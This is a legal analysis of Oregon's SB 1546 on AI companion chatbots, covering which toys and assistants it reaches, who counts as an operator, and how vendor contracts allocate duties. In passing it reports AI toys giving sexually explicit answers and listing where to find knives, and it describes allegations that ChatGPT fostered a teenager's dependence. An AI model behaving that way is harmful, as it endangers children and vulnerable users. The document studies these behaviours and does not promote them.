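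The plaintiff's best answer relies on the words "functions as" and "acts as". Grem contains a speaker, as a television or a car does, but people buy it as a playmate. "Voice command interface" describes a way to operate something, and a child who tells Grem about her day is not operating it. "Virtual assistant" doesn't fit either, because an assistant does tasks for its user. The maker's hyperlink argument is weaker than it looks, because Grem and Bondu already provide written transcripts and the act's definition of a companion platform includes combinations of software and hardware. On the second argument about voice activation, Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Curio's Grok rocket and the Ropet robotic pet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on.

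The plaintiff's reading is more natural for a toy sold as a best friend, but it has the awkward result that the same model with the same personality could be an excluded device in a plain cylinder and a covered companion in a plush bear. A bear sold as a bedtime speaker that plays stories on command would be very hard to classify. Miko's maker might try the education exclusion, since the robot comes with educational games, but the tagline makes it hard to argue that the software operates "solely" for education.

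If SB 1546 covered chatbot toys, it would address only some of the problems that testers have found. The consumer group US PIRG Education Fund tested seven of these toys for its November 2026 report, and Daily Voice describes the results. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, marketed for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. If the bunny is a companion, its operator could hardly deny having reason to believe that its users are minors, and would have to take reasonable measures to keep it from suggesting sexual conduct to them. The GoLabs AI Panda listed ten places to find knives in a house. SB 1546 has no general rule against such answers, only a rule against content that encourages suicide or self-harm.

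FoloToy's Kumma bear, which had discussed sex at length in the group's 2025 tests, cut off inappropriate conversations this time. That improvement would not exclude the bear from the law, because the device exclusion, unlike the one for games, does not depend on which topics the software avoids. The date of sale doesn't matter either, because the duty to have a suicide protocol depends on access. A covered toy given at Christmas, before the law takes effect, needs a protocol in place on January 1.

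## Whether ChatGPT and other general-purpose assistants are covered

None of the three exclusions mentions general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Whether SB 1546 covers them therefore depends on the main definition and, if an assistant meets it, on the exclusion for work software.

Some people who discussed the bill publicly assumed it would cover general-purpose assistants. Jefferson Public Radio reported in February 2026 that it would require "AI programs such as ChatGPT" to remind users more regularly that they were talking to software. But that report partly described the bill as introduced, so it is weak evidence about the definition that passed.

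Senator Reynolds also seems to have had such assistants in mind. When the host of Frost's program asked how to keep a useful chatbot from turning toxic, she answered that operators control this, and added, "Let's just stick with the math help." Her answer makes little sense unless the law applies to a chatbot that starts out helping with math. But she said this after both chambers had voted, so a court would give it little weight.

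Commentators disagree about whether the law covers general-purpose assistants. Baker Botts tells clients that they "fall outside scope" but gives no reason, and ChatGPT can do the same things that lead the firm to suspect that HR assistants may be covered. The Future of Privacy Forum says the California and Washington laws may cover general-purpose chatbots, but does not mention them when it discusses Oregon's law.

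### The case for coverage

Memory, the first of the three behaviors, is now a common feature of general-purpose assistants. Meta added memory to its assistant in January 2025, and in April OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to all of a user's past conversations. In August, Google began letting Gemini draw on earlier chats, and in October Anthropic brought memory to individual Claude subscribers. The companies present memory as a way to personalize answers. A plaintiff would argue that it also encourages "ongoing engagement", since an assistant that knows a user's history is harder to leave.

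The third behavior, a continuing dialog on personal matters, is also easy to find. A woman who returns to ChatGPT every few days to discuss her divorce gets replies that continue the previous conversation.

Unprompted emotional questions are rarer, but companies have begun to let assistants message users first. ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, prepares a daily briefing from a user's chats and any connected calendar. AI agents can also browse the web, send email and make purchases for a user. An agent that reads a user's email might learn that her father is in the hospital and ask how she is holding up, which would be an unprompted emotional question. Asking whether to move her Thursday meeting would also be unprompted, but hardly emotional.

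Some assistants also have settings that make them seem more like a particular person. OpenAI lets users choose a personality for ChatGPT and has offered one called "Friendly". Meta lets people create characters in a tool called AI Studio, and in July 2025 it confirmed that it was testing a feature that lets these characters send follow-up messages to people who had already chatted with them. A character that writes to a user two days after a chat to ask whether she still feels lonely comes much closer to the law's definition of a companion than an assistant that replies only when prompted.

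A plaintiff would still have to prove that the company designed all this to simulate a relationship. An Oregon plaintiff could make allegations about design similar to those in the lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents filed against OpenAI in California in 2025. They allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to remember intimate details and show human-like empathy in order to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI has denied that it caused Raine's death.

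### The case against coverage

The companies would answer that each feature has an obvious purpose other than friendship, and that combining useful features with a warm manner does not amount to a design to simulate a relationship. With ChatGPT's memory, a programmer doesn't have to explain her project every morning, and a daily briefing saves her from checking the news and her calendar. A friendly tone makes almost any product more pleasant to use.

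Nieubuurt's official summary of the bill gives the companies some support. It describes AI chatbots in general, then says that "AI companion chatbots" may simulate interpersonal relationships. Legislators who read it would have seen companions as one kind of chatbot. But the summary also says that chatbots generally communicate like a friend, and it carries a notice that the committee has not adopted or endorsed it.

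The companies' best argument concerns the second behavior. Assistants ask many questions, but most of those questions respond directly to what the user has just written, even when the subject is emotional.

SB 1546 could therefore fail to cover a case like Raine's, the kind that prompted the law. Kristin Bride told Frost's program that Raine began with homework help, which "transitioned into an emotional relationship". Memory and personal dialog would be easy to prove in such a case. But neither Bride nor Reynolds described ChatGPT raising an emotional subject that Raine had not raised first. A lawyer would have to find emotional questions in the transcripts that Raine had not prompted, and then show that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to ask them.

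OpenAI can also point to its October 2025 announcement that it had trained ChatGPT to discourage users from relying on it in place of other people, and that it would test new models for emotional reliance before release. These efforts make it harder to argue that emotional reliance is part of ChatGPT's design. But the announcement would also help a plaintiff prove that OpenAI knew some users had grown attached, which would matter if OpenAI later added a feature likely to deepen that attachment.

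### How much of the use is emotional

Heavy emotional use would not by itself make an assistant a companion, but it could be evidence of what the company knew and chose to encourage. Three company analyses give some idea of the extent of emotional use: *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI researchers and outside economists; Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025); and OpenAI's October 2025 announcement, which included an estimate of emotional attachment.

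| Analysis | Method and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | Automated classification of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 | 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% games and role-play |
| Anthropic | Automated analysis that began with about 4.5 million Claude conversations | 2.9% were emotional or personal, including advice and coaching; companionship and role-play together made up under 0.5% |
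| OpenAI | Automated detection among people who use ChatGPT in a given week | About 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment |

These small shares still amount to many messages. Chatterji and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, and 1.9% of that is about 340 million. They also excluded users who had said they were under 18, and Anthropic requires Claude's users to be adults. Neither study therefore provides much evidence about teenagers, the group Oregon's legislators were most worried about.

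Surveys produce far higher figures because they count people instead of messages. Someone who asks ChatGPT for thirty spreadsheet formulas and confides in it once adds little to the emotional share of messages, but she can truthfully tell a pollster she has used it as a friend. This helps explain how one in four young adults could report such use in the survey Nieubuurt cited.

Jefferson Public Radio also reported Common Sense Media's finding that 72% of teenagers use AI companions. That figure comes from a spring 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 and includes those who had tried a companion even once. Common Sense Media described companions to respondents as digital friends or characters, in contrast to assistants that mainly answer questions. The 72% is therefore a poor measure of how many teenagers confide in ChatGPT, although some respondents may have counted ChatGPT as a companion.

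In court, the companies would cite the low shares of companionship messages to argue that companionship is a side effect of a product built for other things. A plaintiff would reply that a company with hundreds of millions of these messages a week cannot claim to be surprised by them. Both could be right, since a company can know about a use without designing for it.

### Whether an assistant can operate "solely" for work

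An assistant that met the main definition would be covered unless an exclusion applied. "Productivity" and "information analysis" describe much of what people do with ChatGPT, and "education" covers checking Japanese homework with Gemini, a use that a listener described to Frost's program.

The difficulty is the word "solely", which requires every purpose to be on the list. People also ask assistants for bedtime stories, jokes, horoscopes and family advice, and companies build and advertise them for a wide range of uses. Even if a court overlooked a trivial unlisted purpose, entertainment and personal advice are too large a part of a general-purpose assistant to count as trivial. Companionship is a small share of use, but that does not solve the problem, because these other purposes are also unlisted.

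"Information analysis" would be too broad a category if it included every answer a chatbot gives, as a company might argue it does. It would then also include what Juniper, the hypothetical friendship app, does when it works out why a user is upset with her sister.

ChatGPT would fit New York's exclusion more easily, because an assistant can be "primarily" for work and still have other uses. Oregon's exclusion uses a stricter word, so whether the law covers a general-purpose assistant will probably depend on the main definition.

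The case for exempting versions made for employers is stronger. If an accounting firm licenses an assistant for its staff, connects it to client files and instructs it to decline personal conversations, that installation arguably operates solely for productivity and business operations, even though the public uses the same model for personal purposes.

### A companion inside an assistant

In July 2025, xAI added animated "companions" to its general-purpose assistant, Grok. One of them, Ani, was a flirtatious anime character whose affection users could raise by talking to her. It would be hard to argue that xAI designed Ani mainly to analyze information. If such a character also remembers users and asks unprompted questions about their feelings, it could count as an AI companion under SB 1546 even if the rest of the assistant does not.

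The act's wording allows this. It defines a companion as "a system", which can be part of a larger product, and a companion platform as a website or app that lets people interact with a companion. On this reading, the character is the companion and the assistant's app is the platform.

Both alternatives would lead to strange results. If a court could judge only the product as a whole, the maker of a girlfriend app could avoid the law by adding enough other tools, such as a calculator and a translator, to make romance a minor feature. If one companion feature made every other feature in the app a companion, a spreadsheet helper would count as one without having any of the three behaviors.

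Even if the character is treated separately, the company would need a suicide protocol before letting Oregonians into the app, including those who never open the character. SB 1546 bars operators from giving users access to a companion "or artificial intelligence companion platform" without such a protocol.

The act is less clear about what the protocol must do elsewhere in the app, such as when a user types a suicidal message to the spreadsheet helper. It requires methods for detecting such input "from the user", without specifying which part of the platform the user is in, but it requires only the companion to give a crisis referral. The company could argue that it has no obligation to the user in this case. A plaintiff could answer that detecting the message and then ignoring it makes no sense, and the company would have little reason to defend that result, since it already has a referral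 ready.

Choosing "Friendly" in ChatGPT's settings changes how it phrases an answer about mortgage rates, but that change in tone doesn't make it a companion unless it also uses the three behaviors to simulate a relationship. It would be much harder to argue that the law doesn't cover a "partner" setting that sends goodnight messages and asks whether the user missed it.

### How other states draw the line

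Other states have reduced the uncertainty by using different tests. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), written by two lawyers at ZwillGen, identifies three approaches to scope and calls the one in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska the broadest. Those states' laws cover conversational AI that is open to the public, whether or not it was designed for relationships. Tobey and colleagues add Connecticut to the group.

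The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act*, for example, covers a program that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". A company could argue that its assistant primarily does work and that conversation is only how users give it instructions. That argument is weak because the law exempts programs on a narrow topic and programs designed and marketed mainly for business use. Those exemptions would be largely unnecessary if the definition already excluded any chatbot that does useful work.

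The argument that general-purpose assistants are not covered is slightly stronger under the Iowa Legislature's *Senate File 2417*, which covers AI with "the primary purpose" of simulating human conversation. An assistant's maker can say that its purpose is to help people, whatever form the help takes. But Iowa also exempts research tools, narrow-topic programs and shopping assistants, so the same counterargument probably applies.

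Coverage in California and Washington depends on whether a chatbot can sustain a relationship. An assistant that can remember a lonely user and talk with him every night seems able to do so, even if most people use it to write emails.

| Law | Test | Stand-alone assistant such as ChatGPT | Assistant built into another app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Design to simulate a relationship through three behaviors | Probably not covered, unless it has a companion mode or starts emotional conversations by design | Same test, with no special exemption |
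| California and Washington | Ability to sustain a relationship | Probably covered if it remembers users | Same test, with no special exemption |
| Idaho and Nebraska | Primarily simulates human conversation | Very likely covered | Exempt if the surrounding app is not itself conversational AI |
| Iowa | Primary purpose of simulating human conversation | Probably covered | Exempt if the surrounding app lacks that purpose |

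The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) uses much the same definition as Idaho's. Governor Jared Polis signed that act on May 29, 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as Oregon's. A national company will therefore have to prepare ChatGPT-like products for chatbot rules in January, whatever an Oregon court decides. Coverage under Oregon's law matters mostly because of lawsuits. Iowa and Nebraska, for instance, leave enforcement to their attorneys general and cap civil penalties at $500,000 per operator, whereas Oregon lets injured individuals sue and sets no cap.

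### Adam's Law in California

California named its second companion law after Raine. *A Victory for Children*, a California State Senate press release by the bill's authors, attributes his death to "coaching by ChatGPT". They evidently believed the law would apply to assistants like the one he used.

The final text of California's SB 1119, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps the definition of "companion chatbot" from SB 243, the state's 2025 law. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee described an earlier version of the bill the same way. Eichen and Leong conclude that the definition probably captures some general-purpose chatbots, because a chatbot need only be able to recall past interactions and meet a user's social needs when prompted.

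Adam's Law narrows the list of operators by leaving out colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational settings and employers that provide one only to their own personnel. These exceptions apply only to the new chapter on children, so they do not release a college from the older duties in SB 243. Oregon deals with the same institutions through its exclusion for work software, which depends on the software's purpose rather than the type of organization.

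Adam's Law may also affect how assistants behave in Oregon. From July 2027, companies whose chatbots admit children in California must turn off memory of past conversations and push notifications for those children by default. Only a parent can change these settings, although the rules on memory are looser for users aged 16 and over. If a company used the same defaults for children in Oregon, the chatbot they used would lack most of what the first behavior requires and would have fewer ways to start an emotional conversation.

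Switching the assistant's memory off for children would help the company argue that the version they use is not a companion, but it would not settle the matter, because the company still designed the assistant with that memory. The company would have a stronger argument if it offered children a separate product that had no such memory.

### Google and the exemption for built-in chatbots

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, a March 2026 investigation, found that bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska were strikingly similar in structure to SB 1546, but all except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service. Transformer pointed out that this exemption could help Meta and Google, which have put chatbots into products that people already use for other things.

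Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing on March 18. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". The evidence establishes that Google tried to influence several of these bills, but not that it wrote them.

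The statutes support the suspicion of a common source, but only for some provisions. Oregon, Iowa and Nebraska list the same four kinds of statement that a chatbot should not make to a minor, in the same order and nearly the same words, from claims of sentience to romantic role-play between adults and minors. Their definitions of what the law covers have much less in common.

The exemption survived in several states. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) enacted rules for conversational AI, with the exemption, as part of an act that also protects farmers' data, although Transformer had expected Nebraska's bill to die in committee. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* began with a similar exemption. In May, a Senate committee adopted a narrower one in its *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, which denied the exemption to features of social media platforms and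 to programs designed to simulate emotional companionship. Senators amended the bill again on the floor three days later.

Oregon's law, unlike Idaho's, has no exemption for chatbots built into products that are not themselves conversational AI services. Gemini drafting a reply in Gmail would still have to meet the main definition to count as a companion. The missing exemption matters for a product that does meet the definition, such as an Instagram character that Meta built to act as a girlfriend, remember a user's troubles and message him about them. Oregon's narrower law would cover that character, while Idaho's broad law would probably exempt it because Instagram is not itself a conversational AI service.

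## Who counts as an operator

Only an operator can violate SB 1546, so a person injured by an AI companion has to work out which business or businesses are operators. Meta would have difficulty denying that it is an operator of a girlfriend chatbot that it built, runs and offers to the public on Instagram. With many business chatbots, separate companies build the product, run it and offer it to the public.

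Under section 1(1)(d) of the Oregon Legislature's enrolled text, an operator is a person that "controls or makes" a companion or companion platform "available to users in this state". "Available" goes only with "makes", because "controls a companion available" is ungrammatical. A person is therefore an operator if it controls a companion or platform, or if it makes one available to users in Oregon. The law firm Baker Botts shortens the quotation to "controls or makes available". Morgan Lewis, another law firm, gives both Oregon and Washington a definition based on making a companion available or controlling access to it, which is Washington's wording.

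### Whether a controller needs users in Oregon

If "available" goes only with "makes", so does the phrase after it, "to users in this state". Read literally, the definition would then cover a Berlin company that controls a companion and offers it only in Germany, and that company would have to post a report by December 31 each year.

A court is unlikely to accept that. Courts generally presume that a state legislature means to regulate matters connected with that state, and the act's central prohibition is on giving "users in this state" access without a suicide protocol. Under ORS 174.010, judges may not insert words into a statute, but a judge could find the limit in the act's duties without adding words to the definition. The Berlin company faces little risk anyway, since an Oregon court would normally lack jurisdiction over a business with no connection to the state.

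The grammar matters more for a company that has no Oregon customers of its own. Suppose a Texas firm controls a companion that only other businesses offer to the public, and one of those businesses is a store with shoppers in Portland. The store makes the companion available to them, but the Texas firm is an operator on the literal reading because it controls the companion. It is also an operator on a narrower reading that requires the companion to have users in Oregon.

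"Users in this state" most naturally means people who are in Oregon when they use the companion. A Californian visiting Portland would count, and an Oregonian on vacation in Hawaii probably would not. A companion on a public website is available in Oregon unless the operator blocks visitors who are there. If someone disguises her location to get around the block, it would be hard to say the operator made the companion available to her.

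### What "controls" means and what it adds

The act does not define "controls". The word could cover anyone who can switch a companion off, including the company that rents out the servers. It could also cover only those who can decide how the companion behaves, such as what character it plays and how it answers a suicidal message. The narrower reading fits the act better, because an operator has to "cause" the companion to make certain disclosures to minors, and someone who can only switch it off cannot do that.

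The definition does not require control to be complete or exclusive. If a vendor manages a companion's memory and a store writes its instructions, both may control it.

Other states' definitions help show what the word adds. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of that state's law and the Washington Legislature's final text both refer to making something available, while the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) uses "operates for or provides".

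| Law | Who is an operator |
|---|---|
| Oregon | A person that controls a companion or companion platform, or makes one available to users in the state |
| California | A person who makes a companion platform available to a user in the state |
| Washington | A person or entity that makes a companion available, or controls access to it, for users in the state |
| New York | A person or business that operates a companion for a user or provides one, including a member, affiliate, subsidiary or beneficial owner that does so |

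The word "controls", which California's definition lacks, mainly extends Oregon's definition to companies that work behind another company's brand. The Texas firm could argue in California that only the store makes the platform available, but that argument would not help it in Oregon, where controlling the platform is enough to make it an operator.

In Washington's law, the phrase "for users in this state" follows both verbs, so nobody there needs to argue about the Berlin company. Washington's law also covers controlling *access* to a companion, as distinct from controlling the companion itself. A gym that gives its members passwords to a coaching companion controls access, so it is an operator in Washington even if it decides nothing about what the companion says. An Oregon plaintiff would argue instead that the gym made the companion available, and would probably succeed.

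New York's definition lists owners and affiliates, but the words "operates for or provides" seem to apply to them too, so passive ownership should not be enough there. Oregon's definition lists neither. A parent company that dictates how its subsidiary's companion behaves could be an operator in Oregon because it controls the companion. An investor that merely owns shares has some control over the company, which is different from controlling the companion.

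### Companies, individuals and public bodies

SB 1546 does not define "person", so the general definition in ORS 174.100 applies unless the context requires otherwise. The Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 174 — Construction of Statutes; General Definitions* (2023) says that "person" includes individuals, corporations, associations, firms, partnerships, limited liability companies and joint stock companies. This covers nonprofits, because a nonprofit corporation is a corporation and an unincorporated club is an association. A charity that gives retirees a free companion chatbot can therefore be an operator.

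Because individuals are on the list, a plaintiff might sue the executive who decided how a companion behaves. The usual answer would be that the company controls its product and the executive only acts for it. Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243* (2025) expects most operators under California's similar law to be companies, but warns that plaintiffs could combine that law with the state's Unfair Competition Law to pursue officers and employees who took part in a violation.

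Public universities, school districts, cities and state agencies are not on the list. The word "includes" suggests that the list may be incomplete, and other Oregon statutes support arguments on both sides:

- ORS 15.400, which concerns the choice between different states' laws, defines a person as anyone within the general definition "and a public body". The addition would be unnecessary if the general definition already covered public bodies.
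- ORS 468.005, an environmental statute, lists corporations and then separately lists public corporations, the state and its agencies. That suggests that "corporations" alone means private ones.
- ORS 465.265, in the public health code, states that "person" does not include the state or its agencies. A drafter would have had less reason to write that if the word never included them.

Chapter 174 defines "public body" and counts public universities among "special government bodies". But those definitions apply only to statutes that refer to them, and SB 1546 doesn't refer to them. A plaintiff could point to the exclusion for education and patient care, which suggests that legislators thought schools and hospitals might be operators. Many schools and hospitals are public, though the exclusion would make sense even if only private ones could be operators.

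A plaintiff may be able to sue a public body even if that body is not a "person". In *E. J. T. v. Jefferson County* (2022), the Oregon Supreme Court considered a law that allows suits against any "person" who permits the abuse of a vulnerable person. It held that a claim under that law could proceed against a county through the Oregon Tort Claims Act, which makes public bodies liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. The court declined to decide whether a county is a "person", because the deputy sheriff accused of the wrong undeniably was one.

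A claim under SB 1546 would probably be a tort in the same sense, since the act imposes a duty and gives injured individuals a right to damages. But the plaintiff would need to show that an employee was personally an operator. It is harder to show that a university's software manager "controls" a chatbot the university bought than to show that a deputy ignored a report of abuse. The Tort Claims Act also limits what a plaintiff can recover from a public body, and in an earlier case that the court cited, that limit applied to attorney fees. Baker Botts's example of a university that runs an AI tutor therefore applies more clearly to a private university than to a public one.

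### Small operators and unpaid ones

The definition of an operator sets no minimum number of users or amount of revenue. It covers free companions, and it applies regardless of who wrote the software or trained the model. A student who puts a free companion online for twenty classmates has the same duties as a company with twenty million users, including the yearly report.

Oregon's act also does not limit "users" to people with personal purposes, as Washington's and New York's laws do, so an employer can become an operator by giving its staff a companion. Both of those laws also exclude the operator's own agents from "users". Oregon's does not, which may affect testing. If a company asks employees in Portland to test a companion before launch, they are arguably "users in this state", and the company would need its suicide protocol in place before the test began. The company could reply that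 testers work on the product rather than use it in the ordinary sense, but adopting the protocol early would cost less than disputing the point.

### One companion and five participants

Suppose a vendor builds Wren, a chatbot character that befriends people, remembers their troubles and asks about them unprompted. Wren runs on a language model that the vendor rents from a model developer. The vendor offers Wren in its own phone app, which people download from an app store. It also licenses Wren to a clothing store, which puts the character on its website as a confidante for shoppers. The phone app also lets people publish their own characters, and a hobbyist creates Captain Holt, a widowed sailor who comforts the lonely. Assume that both characters meet the law's main definition of a companion and that no exclusion applies.

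| Participant | Control | Availability to Oregon users | Operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Controls the model, but not the characters | Supplies a component to the vendor | Probably not |
| Vendor | Controls both characters' behavior and the app | Offers both in its app | Yes |
| Clothing store | Controls its website and perhaps Wren's instructions there | Offers Wren to shoppers | Yes |
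| App store | Controls neither character | Offers the app that contains them | Unsettled |
| Hobbyist | Controls the captain's description | Published the captain | Unsettled |

The **model developer** can change Wren's manner by updating the model, and can shut her down by closing the vendor's account. A plaintiff would call that control. The developer would answer that it controls a general tool and that the vendor decides what to make with it. This answer seems better because the act refers to control of a companion or its platform, and the model alone is neither if the vendor supplies the character, memory and app. The answer would be weaker if the developer also hosted Wren's memory and wrote the instructions that made her affectionate.

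Idaho law protects the developer of a model from liability for violations by a third party's chatbot. Oregon has no such clause, so a developer there has to rely on the definition of "operator". Washington's *HB 2225*, as introduced, covered anyone who "develops" a companion, but the final version does not. Even the introduced version referred to developing a companion, which is different from developing a model.

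The **vendor** is the clearest operator because it controls Wren wherever she appears. It remains responsible for her on the store's website even if no shopper has heard of the vendor. The bill as introduced placed the duty to give notice on both the operator of a platform and the "provider" of a companion, a term it left undefined. The legislature later removed "provider." A vendor could argue that legislators meant to release companies that only supply a companion to others, but the word "controls" still covers a vendor that runs one.

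The clothing store is an operator even if it cannot change Wren's responses. It makes Wren available by putting the chatbot on its site. It also controls the site, which is a companion platform because shoppers talk to Wren through it.

The **hobbyist** is arguably an operator. He wrote Captain Holt's personality, can edit or delete it, and chose to publish the character, and the definition includes individuals who charge nothing. But the law defines a companion as "a system", and he controls only a few paragraphs of text inside the vendor's system. He cannot see the captain's conversations or detect a suicidal message, and a court would probably hesitate to require a clinical protocol from him when the law already requires one from the vendor. He would have no such argument if he downloaded an open model, ran the captain on a rented server and posted the link, because he alone would then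 control the companion and offer it to the public.

More than one person can be an operator of the same companion. The definition covers "a person" that meets its terms and doesn't limit how many can. The vendor and the store may be able to share some of the work. For example, one clear notice on the store's page tells a shopper that Wren is a machine, whichever company put it there. But each operator has to publish its protocol on its own website and report its referrals. If both count the same crisis referral, the public totals will be too high. The act also doesn't specify whether a shopper could collect the $1,000 minimum from each company if both violated the act.

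### App stores, hosts and the word "facilitates"

The definition of a companion platform covers any website, app or similar product that "allows or facilitates operation of and interaction with" a companion. Gluck calls this the most detailed platform definition of the three West Coast laws. It is also very broad if read literally, because phones and web browsers both allow people to run a companion and talk to it. On that reading, a phone's manufacturer would need a suicide protocol before it could sell the phone in Oregon.

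The word "and" provides some limit, because a platform has to help with both operation and interaction. A cloud company that rents servers to Wren's vendor helps to operate her, but users do not deal with it, though a plaintiff might argue that carrying their messages counts as helping with interaction. An app store helps people obtain the app but normally takes no part in the conversations. The phone and the browser meet both conditions, so excluding them requires another limit. The defined term suggests one, because an "artificial intelligence companion platform" sounds like a service that offers companions, as Wren's app does, rather than a general-purpose tool like a phone.

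A messaging service would be harder to classify. Suppose Wren's vendor also lets people chat with her through a messaging app. If the app merely carries the messages, it resembles a telephone line. But if it also has a directory of companions, recommends Wren to lonely users and gives her vendor tools to message them first, it helps the vendor operate Wren and helps users talk with her, so there is a strong case for calling it a platform.

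The app store might be an operator even if it is not a platform. Wren's app plainly is a platform, and a person who makes a platform available to Oregon users is an operator. People commonly say that an app is "available" in an app store. The Idaho Legislature anticipated this and provided that app stores and search engines are not operators solely because they provide access. Oregon's act has no similar sentence, so a plaintiff could argue that it covers them.

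The store would reply that the duties make no sense for it. The rules on minors refer to a user of "the operator's" companion, and the store does not consider Wren its own. It cannot read her conversations or make her refer anyone to a crisis line. Nieubuurt's official summary places the reporting duty on "platform operators", a term that fits the vendor better than a store that lists its app. California also gives app stores a different role. A separate law there requires them to send apps a signal of the user's age range and leaves the app's developer to apply the rules for children, according to ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI 'Companion Chatbot' Regulation* (2025).

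The argument from inability has a weakness, because the clothing store may also be unable to read Wren's conversations and is still an operator. A better distinction is that the clothing store chose Wren and presents her as part of its own service, while the app store lists her among a huge number of other companies' products. A court would probably accept that distinction, but the literal text favors the plaintiff. An app store might also rely on section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which blocks many claims that treat an online service as the publisher of someone else's content. How far that protection applies to chatbot output is unsettled.

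### Why a license gives no protection

The clothing store does not need to have built Wren or understand how she works to be an operator. The definition requires only that a person control a companion or make one available. Baker Botts warns that the law may apply to a company even if it licensed its tool from a vendor. Eichen and Leong say that under state chatbot laws in general, an organization that makes a bot available to users is responsible for compliance, whichever language model or provider it uses. Gunderson Dettmer adds that in California, a company cannot delegate its duties to the model's provider.

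These readings are right about the store, but Eichen and Leong describe the operator as the entity that deploys the chatbot to the public. That description is incomplete in Oregon, where the vendor is also an operator if it controls the companion, so the store and the vendor cannot both avoid operator status by pointing to each other.

The warning about licensed tools applies only if the tool is an AI companion. A retailer that licenses a chatbot to track parcels is not an operator, no matter how many Oregonians use it, because it does not control a companion or make one available. A company should therefore check whether its tool is a companion before renegotiating the contract.

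### What the store owes and the vendor knows

Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that companies that license chatbots may have limited visibility into the product and control over it. This is a practical problem under SB 1546 because the store has to answer for facts that are mostly known and controlled by the vendor.

The store must not let Oregonians talk to Wren until it has a protocol with evidence-based methods for detecting suicidal messages. It can adopt the vendor's protocol as its own, but the vendor's assurance that the product is "safe" does not give the store enough to comply. The store needs to know what the methods are, what evidence supports them, and whether clinical expertise went into Wren's response to a user who remains suicidal after a referral. It also has to publish the protocol's details, which the vendor may regard as a trade secret.

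The store could build its own detector and have its website show the 988 line's details when a shopper types something alarming. This may not satisfy the law's text, because the protocol must require the *companion* to give the referral, and the website's pop-up would be separate. It would still help the shopper, and would be sensible if the vendor's detector were poor.

Counting referrals each year is a separate problem. The store needs its own figure, but the vendor may log every referral that Wren makes across hundreds of clients without recording which client's site the user was on or whether she was in Oregon. The store will still need that figure after the contract ends. If it drops Wren in March 2027, its 2028 report should still include the referrals from January to March, and by then the vendor may have deleted the logs or be unwilling to help.

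The store may know a shopper's age when the vendor doesn't. A 14-year-old might have given her date of birth to the store's loyalty program, while the vendor sees only an anonymous shopper. The store then has reason to think she is a minor, so it owes her the stricter duties even though only the vendor can stop Wren from flirting with her. Whether the store's knowledge also counts against the vendor is unclear, but the text seems to treat each operator's knowledge separately.

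### What a vendor contract can do

A contract can close most of these gaps. Orrick advises companies to add the new duties to the vendor's scope of work, test crisis features with the vendor, and review indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. Baker Botts suggests agreeing on who pays if detection fails and checking whether technology and cyber insurance would cover claims for statutory damages. Both firms' summaries still include the discarded duty to interrupt suicidal conversations, so a company should take the list of required features from the enrolled text.

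For the clothing store, useful terms might look like this:

| Subject | What the vendor could promise | What remains with the store |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A monthly count of referrals to Oregon users of the store's site, including after the contract ends | Posting the report |
| Protocol | A description that the store may publish, with the supporting evidence | Having and publishing a protocol |
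| Testing | Permission to send Wren scripted suicidal messages before launch and after updates | Acting on poor results |
| New features | Notice before any change to memory, character or unprompted messages, with the change off until the store agrees | Deciding whether the change affects its duties |
| Minors | A restricted version that the store can switch on for a particular user | Telling the vendor which users are minors |
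| Indemnity | Payment of the store's losses if Wren fails to work as promised | Liability to the injured user |

A business benefits from notice of new features even if its chatbot is not a companion today. The parcel-tracking retailer has no duties under SB 1546, but it could become an operator if its vendor gave the chatbot all three behaviors and a persona designed to befriend customers. A clause that keeps such features off by default protects the retailer better than a promise to compensate it later.

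Good contract terms may also help the store defend a lawsuit. Several of the duties toward minors require only "reasonable measures". A store that demanded a restricted version, tested it and fixed the faults can argue that it took such measures, even if Wren once said something romantic to a child. The store could not use the same evidence to excuse having no suicide protocol, because the act makes having one a condition of giving users access.

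The vendor's contract doesn't bind the shopper, who never agreed to it. She can sue the store for its own violation, and the store must then try to recover the money from the vendor. Suppose the store pays $24,000 a year for Wren, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. A hundred shoppers each prove that one violation by the store injured them, and each has actual damages below $1,000. The store owes them $100,000 in total, and possibly their attorney fees. Even if the vendor pays the full $24,000 under the indemnity, the store pays the remaining $76,000. If the vendor has gone out of business, the store pays everything.
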